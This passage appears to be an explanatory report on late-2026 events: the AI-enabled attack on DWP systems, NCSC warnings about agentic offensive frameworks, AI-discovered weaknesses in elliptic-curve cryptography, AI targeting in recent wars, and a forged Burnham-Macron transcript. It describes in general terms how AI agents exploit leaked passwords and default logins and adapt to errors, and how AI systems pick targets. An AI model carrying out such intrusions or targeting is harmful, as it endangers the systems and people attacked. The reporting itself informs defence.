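By Tuesday 1 December, staff could again use some internal systems, including those for running Universal Credit. The public site for Universal Credit returned on Wednesday, after six days, but pension and PIP services stayed offline (AIAIAI.FYI, *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*, 2026). The department still could not verify new claimants' identities online (Carter, *Universal Credit Website Back Online*, 2026). On Thursday it warned that access might be intermittent (Peters, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption*,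 2026).

The department itself switched these services off as a precaution, so the outage is a poor measure of how far the attackers got. A department that finds an intruder early and shuts everything down may cause more visible disruption than one that never notices.

### What the government said about AI

Burnham made the claim on Monday 30 November to the Commons Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister on government policy. He first said that the "speed and nature" of the activity pointed to AI tools, then went further in the same answer, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin (2026) pointed out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that he did not describe what the attackers had done.

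Other parts of the government were more cautious that day. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that investigations were continuing and that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons "we believe" that AI tools had enabled a deliberate and malicious attack. His department's notice, last updated the day before, did not mention AI.

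McFadden's version is probably the safest guide to the official position. Someone in government had reached a judgement, but ministers have not said which agency made it or how confident it was. Burnham was also using the hearing to argue for international rules on AI, and Downing Street cited the attack as a reason to do more at home. The judgement could still be right, but these aims are a reason to want the evidence for it.

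### What speed can show

An attacker who tries thousands of passwords in a minute is using automation, but not necessarily AI, because ordinary scripts are fast too. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a tiny program with no AI in it, reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. *Securing AI*, by the security company Darktrace, describes a newer case in which automated attacks broke into a vulnerable cloud machine less than 120 seconds after it went online. Darktrace also found malware written by an AI model in attacks on the same flaw, but the speed of the break-in alone would not have shown that AI was involved.

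The attack's "nature" could be better evidence, though Burnham did not say what he meant by it. A simple script follows fixed steps and fails when something happens that its author did not foresee. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar error message and change its next attempt within seconds. A skilled person can also adapt, but usually more slowly. If the department's logs show that the attacker responded quickly and appropriately to quirks of the department's systems, AI becomes by far the most likely explanation.

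An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 attacks used AI and 100 did not. If 90 of the AI attacks and 30 of the others were very fast, then 75% of the fast attacks used AI. That justifies "suggested", but hardly "confirming". If 90 of the AI attacks also adapted within seconds, and only 3 of the others seemed to, an attack with that pattern would have about a 97% chance of involving AI.

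The answer also depends on how common AI attacks are. If there were 20 AI attacks and 100 others, with the same rates, 18 fast attacks would have used AI and 30 would not have. Inferring AI use from speed alone would then be wrong more often than right.

### A person with a tool, or an agent?

"AI-enabled" could mean that a hacker asked a model to write some code and then carried out the break-in personally, or that a hacker gave an agent a target and left it to choose the steps, run the tools and deal with failures. The number of attacks of the first kind still depends on how many skilled people there are, but one person could run many attacks of the second kind at once.

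The DWP's logs might help to tell these apart, because people stop to read, think and sleep, while an agent can work through the night with only short pauses between steps. But an ordinary script can also run all night, and a person who quickly approves each of an agent's actions would leave much the same record as an agent working alone. The logs also cannot show who chose the target.

The instructions given to the model would settle most of this, and the company that hosts the model may have them. Anthropic, for example, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used its models for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic could count them because it has records of what its users ask for.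 If attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has those records, and investigators may have to seize the attackers' computers to find the instructions.

An autonomous intrusion is at least plausible. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking range AISI has built, which had no deliberately planted flaw (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). This is stronger evidence of what models can do than success on a range designed to be breakable, but it is not evidence of who or what broke into the DWP.

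### The NCSC's "marked rise"

Two days before the DWP detected the attack, the NCSC warned that it had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The warning appeared in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post by Chismon and two colleagues that deals mainly with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to hacking tools. The model plans a series of steps, runs a tool against the target, reads the result and decides what to try next. Security testers built these frameworks to check systems with the owner's permission, but attackers now use them too.

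*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NCSC found such an agent can go from discovering a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. It tries every login and entry point it finds and learns from error messages. Some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gained a foothold inside a network that agents, people or both could then use to go further.

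The only figure came from Burnham, who told MPs that the NCSC had logged more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, as Constantin reported. November's count was more than six times the monthly average for that period. But Burnham gave no totals, so there could have been 12 attacks in those six months and 13 in November, or 1,200 and 1,300. Some of the increase may also come from investigators labelling more attacks as AI-assisted once they know what a framework's traffic looks like.

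Many attacks by AI agents should be easy to recognise for now, because the agents send large volumes of requests and touch almost anything they come across. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the NCSC's caution that future frameworks might be stealthier. If the DWP's attackers used a well-known framework, the government could have based its judgement on the traces it left. Those traces would be much better evidence than speed, but nobody has said publicly that the government relied on them.

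The NCSC's main caveat was that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no new capability. Attackers were finding passwords that programmers had accidentally left in published code, unchanged default logins, and services that required no login. The agency said good basic security would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This complicates any link between the attacks and the flood of newly discovered flaws, because a patch can't help an organisation that has published its own password. In early November, officials said experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC later dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. The two accounts may be consistent because agents were having success with old mistakes.

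It also means that "AI-enabled" is a poor excuse for a breach. The phrase can make an attack sound unstoppable when the attacker may have used a weakness left unfixed for years. Helen Whately, the opposition's work and pensions spokesperson, told the Commons that the DWP had listed cybersecurity as a high risk in its annual report. Nobody outside the investigation knows whether the attackers used a long-standing weakness.

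### Canada's export-permit system

Canada's government made a similar claim on the same day as Burnham. Its Office of the Chief Information Officer said it had detected unauthorised activity in government networks over several weeks, which "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools". KBY Technologies, drawing on The Register, reported that the foreign ministry had detected activity on 25 November in NEXCOL, the system companies use to apply for import and export permits. The ministry took the system offline and restored it on 28 November.

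The Canadian statement is better worded than Burnham's, because "appears" marks the claim as a judgement. It also contains a small clue about the method. Officials warned that some public pages might go offline while they applied security patches, so they evidently thought at least some of the weaknesses were in patchable software. Britain has offered no comparable detail. But Canada published no technical evidence either, and did not say whether the attackers had taken data from NEXCOL.

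The two detections were a day apart, but shared tools would explain the similarity as well as a common attacker would. Artex, the framework the NCSC considered most prominent, was reportedly used in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it. Finding Artex in both British and Canadian logs would therefore not show who had been running it.

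### What remains unknown

The government has not said how the attackers got into the DWP's systems or named a suspect. McFadden said attribution would take time. Burnham said there was "no evidence at this point" that anyone had taken personal data, but some of the affected systems held it, and the department was still investigating whether anyone had accessed or removed information. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring four days into the investigation, because investigators may not yet have examined every system.

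McFadden announced three reviews. The government's chief information security officer will examine the attack and the department's response, outside experts will assess the resilience of its digital systems, and a third review will look at how to speed up cyber defence across government. Ministers also plan to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The amendment would only commit the government to reviewing whether departments should have the same duty.

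The public may never see most of the findings. McFadden would not promise to disclose the attack's scope, origin or cost, or the number of people affected, because he thought too much detail could help future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the entry point secret until other departments have checked for the same weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold the cost or whether a person or an AI agent carried out the attack.

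## Weaknesses found by AI in encryption

Metreweli also said that MI6 was tracking possible attacks on cryptography. These may exploit weaknesses in the mathematics itself, whereas agents that break into systems with leaked passwords exploit mistakes that people can correct. On the day she spoke, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had found such mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

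No public source says that Metreweli knew of the findings in advance. She could have based her remark on the news, because the US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued a public warning three days earlier. The NCSC had heard about the discovery through classified channels, so MI6 may have known too, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

### What public-key cryptography does

Two people who share a secret key can use it to scramble and unscramble their messages. A bank and a new customer share no such key, and strangers may be able to read everything they send each other. Public-key cryptography solves this by giving each party a public key that anyone may see and a private key that never leaves its owner's machine.

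The key pair has two main uses. It keeps messages secret by letting a browser and a bank agree on a fresh shared key over a line others can read. It also lets the holder of the private key make signatures that no one else can make but anyone can check with the public key. A browser uses a signature to confirm that it has reached the real bank, and a phone uses one to confirm that an update came from its maker.

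RSA, a system from the 1970s, is the easiest to show with small numbers. Alice picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. She publishes 33 along with the number 3. To send her the message "4", Bob cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice's private key is 7. She raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and the remainder is 4 again. To sign "4", she raises it to the seventh power and gets the remainder 16. Anyone can cube 16, divide by 33 and see that the remainder is 4. (Real systems add further steps to block various tricks.)

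Alice used the two primes, 3 and 11, to find her private key. She calculated (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the key the same way. Splitting 33 is easy, but RSA-2048, a common version, uses a number 617 digits long, and nobody has published a practical way to split a number that size with existing computers.

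Elliptic-curve cryptography, which is newer and uses shorter keys, relies on a different problem. The user starts from a fixed point on a curve and applies a rule for adding points a secret number of times. The resulting point is the public key. Computing the public key is quick, but working out the secret number from it appears to be extremely hard.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Confidence that they are hard comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them, so AI that is good at mathematics could undermine it. The NSA made this connection in a joint statement with two other US agencies on 2 December, noting that the latest models had solved previously unsolved mathematical problems.

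### A shortcut, a faster computer and a bug

The best published attack on a typical 256-bit elliptic curve needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The table compares this attack with two hypothetical shortcuts, assuming a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

| Steps needed | Time on the machine | Time on a machine 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> (best published attack) | 11 trillion years | 11 billion years |
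| 2<sup>100</sup> (invented shortcut) | 40,000 years | 40 years |
| 2<sup>64</sup> (invented shortcut) | 18 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

A much faster computer makes no practical difference in the top row, while a good enough idea cuts the attack time from trillions of years to seconds. The middle row would also alarm cryptographers, who often call a system "broken" once an attack needs far fewer steps than the system's designers promised, even if nobody can yet run it.

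A large quantum computer would threaten RSA and elliptic curves in another way. Mathematicians have had a fast method for breaking both since the 1990s, but it only runs on a quantum computer far bigger than any that exists, so the obstacle is engineering. If someone finds a fast method for ordinary computers, existing data centres may already be able to run it.

Software bugs are easier to fix than mathematical weaknesses in an encryption algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) mentions the Heartbleed bug of 2014, which let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers running OpenSSL, a popular encryption library. The algorithms were fine, and a patch fixed the library. A mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the algorithm, even those written without mistakes. The remedy is to switch to a different algorithm, which both ends of a connection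 have to support.

### Six days of announcements

In separate research published on Monday 30 November, Anthropic described a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the NCSC advised organisations to keep migrating on the existing timetable.

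On Wednesday the NSA told operators of national security systems, which carry the US government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. These encryption and signature methods are designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use.

The NSA's own notice called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The joint statement that day said that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The two are compatible because the notice was for people guarding secrets that may matter for decades, and a threat can be significant for them long before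 it is immediate or widespread.

*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) lists eight companies that backed the call for migration that night: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematical cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should not underestimate the problem. He suggested that "post-AI" would be a better name for the new standards.

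On Thursday, Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice paper. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not say which algorithms were affected or whether the threat involved quantum computers. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and said people generally should not worry about their bank accounts. His confirmation is useful because it came from a second government, but he did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics.

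Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source on Saturday 5 December.

### What they disclosed and what they withheld

The two companies said they had found the weaknesses separately "in recent months" and had promptly told the US government. They said they had also consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. According to the companies, the weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. They are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

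The joint statement leaves out the names of the algorithms and the resources an attack would require, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings belong in the middle row of the table or nearer the bottom. The assurance that there is no immediate threat suggests the middle row, but it could also mean that an attack is feasible and only the two companies and a few governments know how to carry it out.

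It is less clear whether RSA is affected. The two companies and the US and British governments have not reported a break of RSA-2048, but they have not ruled one out. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA's guidance suggests that RSA with larger, 3,072-bit keys may serve as a stopgap where an immediate upgrade is impossible. Prince was more cautious and advised people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves, Soghoian reports. Earlier press reports that RSA was unaffected were about Anthropic's lattice paper, so they are not evidence either way.

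The main suspected weakness is in 256-bit elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, read the NSA's guidance closely and concluded that these curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his reasoning. He inferred an attack that runs on ordinary computers because the news came from AI companies and nobody had mentioned a leap in quantum hardware. He thought RSA and a larger curve, P-384, might work as a stopgap.

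His inference is clever but not conclusive. The guidance tells operators to find and remove several methods not currently approved for national security systems, but as Matishak and Martin noted, it does not say that anyone has broken them. The NSA may just have been enforcing an existing rule. The security writer Bruce Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256, one of the most common 256-bit curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Together with Valsorda's inference, this makes P-256 the most plausible candidate, but Schneier's source is anonymous and may have relied on the same clues.

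### Why data recorded today matters

The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information so that they can decrypt it later. An intelligence agency that can tap a cable can store the encrypted traffic at little cost and wait for a better attack. If the attack reveals the key that two machines agreed on, the agency can read everything they encrypted with it.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years, and at the end of 2026 it begins a five-year migration to new encryption. The last record it sends under the old encryption, at the end of 2031, must stay secret until the end of 2051. If an adversary who has been recording the hospital's traffic learns to break the old encryption at the end of 2041, they could read every record sent in the ten years before the migration finished, while those records still needed protection.

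In general, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed for migration exceed the years until a practical attack. The hospital needs 20 years of secrecy and five years to migrate, a total of 25, which is well over 15. Migrating in two years would protect three more years of records, but not those the adversary had already copied. A login code that expires in ten minutes is not at risk if the bank finishes migrating before 2041.

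Nobody knows when a practical attack will come. Until December, forecasters mostly estimated when engineers could build a large quantum computer. Now the date may also depend on how quickly AI improves an attack that runs on ordinary computers, which is even harder for outsiders to forecast.

Signatures are less exposed to this problem. Someone who learns to forge a bank's signature in 2041 cannot use it to deceive a customer in 2031. But a satellite or an industrial controller may trust the same signing key for decades, and its owner may be unable to replace that key remotely.

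### How an organisation migrates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent eight years choosing and developing the new standards. The two most important are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattice problems, which can be pictured as large sets of equations whose answers contain small random errors. School algebra would find the unknowns if there were no errors, but nobody has published a fast way to find them when there are, on either an ordinary or a quantum computer.

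These standards replace only the public-key part of a system. Regenscheid's (2026) slides on NIST's plans list RSA, Diffie-Hellman (an older way of agreeing on keys) and the elliptic-curve methods among those to retire. The symmetric encryption that scrambles most of the data can stay if it is strong enough.

NIST advises organisations to identify where they use vulnerable algorithms before planning their replacement. This is tedious because the algorithms may be in web servers, door locks, backup tapes and products from suppliers that no longer exist. An organisation then ranks these uses by how long the data must stay secret and how easily someone could intercept it, and asks suppliers when they will support the new standards. It tests the replacements, switches over, and turns off the old methods so that an attacker cannot trick two machines into falling back on them.

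Much of this happens without the user noticing. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the rest. The figure is encouraging, but a few big browsers and web companies account for a lot of traffic, and it is a poor guide to whether a hospital's internal network is protected.

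The NSA warned that organisations may have to replace hardware that lacks the new protections, so buying such hardware now could be expensive. Organisations also need to be able to change algorithms again, which the NCSC calls "cryptographic agility". Its *Cryptographic agility* (2026), published the day after the US warning, says cryptography is developing "more quickly than we are used to".

The ability to switch encryption algorithms matters because the replacements for RSA have had less scrutiny than RSA itself. Schneier (2026) writes in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that the NSA's call surprised him because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Anthropic's lattice paper gives some support to his concern. A common precaution is to combine an old method with a new one when agreeing on a key, so that an attacker has to break both.

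### The deadlines before and after

President Trump's Executive Order 14412, signed in June 2026, gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. It also started work on a rule that would require federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The deadline for new purchases for national security systems is earlier, 1 January 2027, as Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

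| Systems | Target before 2 December 2026 | Position on 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| New US national security equipment | 1 January 2027 | Same date, with a call to migrate faster overall |
| Most important US federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing on keys, end of 2031 for signatures | No new date |
| Other US federal systems | 2035 | No new date |
| Britain's highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | No change |
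| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |

The US may soon bring forward its deadlines for retiring the old algorithms. NIST had planned to discourage their use after 2030 and forbid it after 2035. In a statement on 3 December, NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian reports that it promised a faster schedule.

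Britain changed its tone but kept its deadline for the highest-priority work, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives as 1 January 2031, in effect the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that some people had treated the timetable as optional because a powerful quantum computer might never arrive, and that this was no longer a defence. If the discovery is serious enough for two AI companies to finish in mid-2027, it is fair to ask why a British power company should have until 2030. Part of the reason must be that a young software company can replace its systems much faster than a utility with 30-year-old equipment.

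### Should the details be public?

Details of a software flaw usually come out soon after the patch. That practice works badly here because replacing the algorithms will take years. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods now, every capable attacker would have them while most of the world still used the old algorithms.

Secrecy also hinders defenders less than it might seem to, because the main advice is the same whichever algorithm is weak. Organisations will eventually have to replace both RSA and elliptic curves. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said people were reading too much into the advisories and called migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. An organisation following this advice can start its inventory without knowing what the models found.

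Soghoian, who writes on privacy and national security, thinks the silence is doing harm. He argues that people without solid information panic, and may rush into upgrades like those made before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing. His worry about botched upgrades is reasonable after the November outages. Within hours of the warning, there were small signs of alarm: four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer address formats. Bitcoin's signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, and bitcoin owners still do not know whether the findings affect it.

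Secrecy also prevents the scrutiny that cryptography depends on. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them", but outside cryptographers cannot study these attempts or confirm that the new standards are free of the same weakness. The new standards probably are, because they use different mathematics, but a cryptographer would want to see the attack before being sure. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

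The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument to defend testing their models' ability to break codes. By the same reasoning, withholding the method would only delay rivals with good models, who would find the same weaknesses themselves. The delay may be short, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months.

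A middle course is to name the algorithms and give a rough estimate of the resources an attack requires, but keep the method private. Defenders could then decide which systems to fix first, and a company that relied on P-256 could move to a stronger stopgap while it waited for post-quantum products. But rivals would also know which algorithms to target with their own models. However, Valsorda and Schneier have already drawn attention to 256-bit curves, so keeping the names secret probably protects much less than it did on 2 December, though the case for keeping the method secret remains strong.

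NIST may have to reveal part of the answer anyway. If its new schedule retires 256-bit elliptic curves years before RSA, readers will infer that the curves are more vulnerable.

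## AI in war and propaganda

Inquisitr quoted Metreweli as saying in Doha that AI was helping "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust". There is good evidence that it accelerates conflict, because armies in at least three recent wars have used AI to find targets faster or to steer drones into them. Her claim about mistrust is harder to judge. Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but the one piece of propaganda she named, a forged phone call, looks like the work of a careless human translator.

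### How much a weapon decides

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of what the press calls AI weaponry does not meet this definition.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What a person does during the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person | Steers the weapon until it hits |
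| AI-assisted targeting | Software suggests, a person approves | Orders or refuses each strike |
| Last-stretch guidance | A person marks it on a screen | Often nothing, if jamming has cut the link |
| Supervised autonomy | Software | Watches, and can stop the attack |
| Full autonomy | Software, within limits fixed before launch | Nothing |

Even the types of weapon in the bottom rows are decades old. Since the Cold War, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy drone, from the 1990s, circles an area and dives on any radar it detects. But a missile or a radar gives off a distinctive signal and is rarely a civilian object. AI now lets a cheap drone recognise a truck or a person from a camera image, which is much more error-prone.

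The rows also overlap in practice. A person who approves a strike after glancing at a screen for a few seconds is formally in control but may add little to the software's decision.

### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI in drones is mainly a response to jamming. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching live video from its camera, and a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred metres. If the pilot marks the target before the link fails, AI software on the drone can track the target and steer towards it.

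*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Kateryna Bondar, 2025), a study for a Washington think tank, estimated that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit needs one or two drones for each hit instead of about seven. Figures like these come mainly from people who make and fly such drones, who have reasons to be optimistic, but even half the improvement would matter to an army short of pilots.

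Bondar also reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million total. The share has probably grown since. In 2025 the company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That number is still small compared with the millions of drones Ukraine now builds each year.

Ukraine's security service said it used 117 drones to attack Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, and that some switched to AI to finish their planned routes when they lost their signal. People had chosen the bases long before. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, can search for and choose targets by itself. If so, it belongs near the bottom of the table, but this is an enemy's account of the drone's abilities and doesn't show how often Russian units use them.

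### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

The best-documented use of AI in Gaza was in deciding whom to attack. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham (2024), writing in the Israeli magazine +972, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

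The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person was involved between the software's output and the bombing, but the accounts differ on how much that person did. The officers gave their account anonymously but in detail.

The Associated Press found in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI tools had risen nearly 200-fold by March 2024 from its level just before the attack of 7 October 2023. The figure measures computing activity, including tasks such as transcription and translation, so it can't be used to work out the number of strikes.

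The United States used AI in its 2026 war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said that AI tools had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds and that people still made the final decision to fire. His command reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners had prepared many of those targets in advance, so it is unclear how much of the pace was due to AI.

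Such a pace can leave officers little time to review each target, even if the rule that a person must approve every strike stays in force. Suppose ten officers each have eight hours a day to review targets, and each target needs one reviewer. An officer can spend eight hours on each target if analysts propose 10 a day, but less than five minutes if software proposes 1,000.

### Precision and miscalculation

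AI can also make attacks more precise. A drone that keeps its target in view is less likely to hit a nearby house. Software can compare a proposed target with maps of schools and hospitals more thoroughly than a tired analyst can. An army that wants to spare civilians could use these advantages to do so.

Whether AI reduces the number of mistaken strikes depends on how many strikes a military orders when using it. If analysts choose 10 targets and are wrong about 20% of them, they make 2 mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but helps them choose 100 targets, they make 10. Guiding a drone accurately is also a separate problem from identifying the right target, since a drone can precisely hit a car that belongs to the wrong man.

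Between states, the danger is that each side responds before it understands what the other has done. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, Britain's chief of defence intelligence, spoke in November of drone incursions that "may or may not be an accident". Jones (2026), in *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*, also recalled a Soviet operation of the early 1980s in which KGB officers counted the lights left on late at Britain's Ministry of Defence, on the theory that more lights meant officials were more likely to be planning an attack. AI could count the lights in every ministry in Europe every minute, but the number of lights would still be a poor indicator of war.

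In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the report. He judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. If both sides let software respond to an apparent attack within seconds, nobody will have time to make such a judgment. Metreweli added a related worry when she described autonomous tools as "trained in this time of tension". A system trained mostly on hostile behaviour may classify an ambiguous act as hostile.

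This argument rests more on reasoning and Cold War history than on recent cases. Speed can also help. If AI does a six-hour analysis in ten minutes, leaders can use the time saved to check it or ask the other government what happened. They lose that benefit if they feel obliged to act as soon as the analysis arrives.

### The phone call that never happened

The forgery Metreweli mentioned purported to be a transcript of a call between Burnham and Macron on 16 October 2026. It consisted of two pages of Japanese with an English translation, which Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) reproduces in full. In the transcript, Macron wants to keep Ukraine fighting until at least 2029, and Burnham wants Russia to lose both Crimea and Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. Burnham also offers MI6's help against "troublemakers" in Europe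 and says its experts are sure that Russia would not use nuclear weapons over Kaliningrad.

An anonymous user called Well-wisher81, who had never posted before, published the fake transcript on the blogging site Medium. Lead Stories dates the post to 30 November and most other accounts to 1 December, a difference that time zones could explain. The Medium post may not have been the first copy. According to h.ua's *Фейкова «стенограма» Макрона й Бернема спричинила дипломатичну ескалацію Росії* (2026), the same English text, with the same mistakes, had appeared on 30 November on Telegraph, which allows anonymous publishing.

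The story then passed through South Africa, according to tracing by the independent Russian outlet Agentstvo cited in *Russian state media and officials amplify dubious Macron-Burnham call transcript* (Lisova, 2026). CAJ News Africa, which had republished material linked to the Wagner mercenary group's founder in 2019, ran the story before it spread widely in Russia, and two other South African outlets copied it. Russian commentators could then point to foreign coverage.

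Pro-war Russian channels on Telegram picked up the blog post at 9.14 p.m. Moscow time on 2 December. The two main state news agencies, TASS and RIA Novosti, both reported it within 13 minutes. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had commented by 9.27 p.m., according to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile. More than 1,900 posts about it appeared on Telegram in just over three hours. Two state agencies and a ministry do not normally respond this quickly to a blog with no followers, so the speed is good evidence of coordination, though not of who wrote the text.

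#### How it came apart

Downing Street told Lead Stories that the two leaders had not spoken on 16 October, and Macron's office called the document fake news. The denials alone prove little, since leaders who had plotted in secret would also deny it. The document's faulty language is better evidence that it is fake. Its English contains the phrase "we must make ensure", and its Japanese has worse errors.

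InternetUA's *"Очевидний фейк"* (2026) lists the errors pointed out by Takashi Hirano, a Japanese journalist who works in Ukraine. The forger spelled Burnham's first name "Enji", where a Japanese writer would put something close to "Andī". Hirano thinks the translator worked from the Cyrillic spelling, which begins with an "e" sound. The text also mixes two widths of numeral in one line and drops a vowel from the word for "preparation", a typical learner's mistake.

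Cyrillic could point to several countries, and Hirano, whom Ukraine has decorated, is hardly neutral. But anyone who reads Japanese can check the mistakes. The Insider's *Japanese translation errors point to Russian origins of fake Burnham-Macron transcript* (2026) reached a similar conclusion.

Hirano also concluded that AI had not done the translation, because a machine would not have made such elementary mistakes. That seems right, since current models write fluent Japanese. Someone could still have used AI to draft the conversation, but there is no public evidence. Metreweli did not say that AI had made the forgery. The case shows that a state with its own news agencies can wage cognitive warfare without AI.

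Meduza's *How Russian propaganda is using a fake Macron–Burnham conversation to frighten Russians* (2026) cites sources close to the Kremlin's domestic policy team who attributed the idea to the Agency for Social Design, a firm whose strategists work for Russia's presidential administration. Britain sanctioned the firm over disinformation in 2024. The sources are anonymous, but their claim fits the firm's record and the way the story spread.

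#### Russia's answer

Russia stood by the transcript. On Thursday 3 December, Zakharova announced that Russia was summoning the British and French ambassadors, and the British ambassador, Nigel Casey, spent about half an hour at the foreign ministry in Moscow the next day, according to Xinhua's *Britain, France deny purported phone call over Ukraine conflict* (2026). Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, had "no doubt about the veracity" of the transcript and said it made a European role in peace talks "very problematic", according to ABC News' *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026). No Russian official offered any evidence. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, conceded that the transcript could be fake but still raised the possibility of a nuclear strike.

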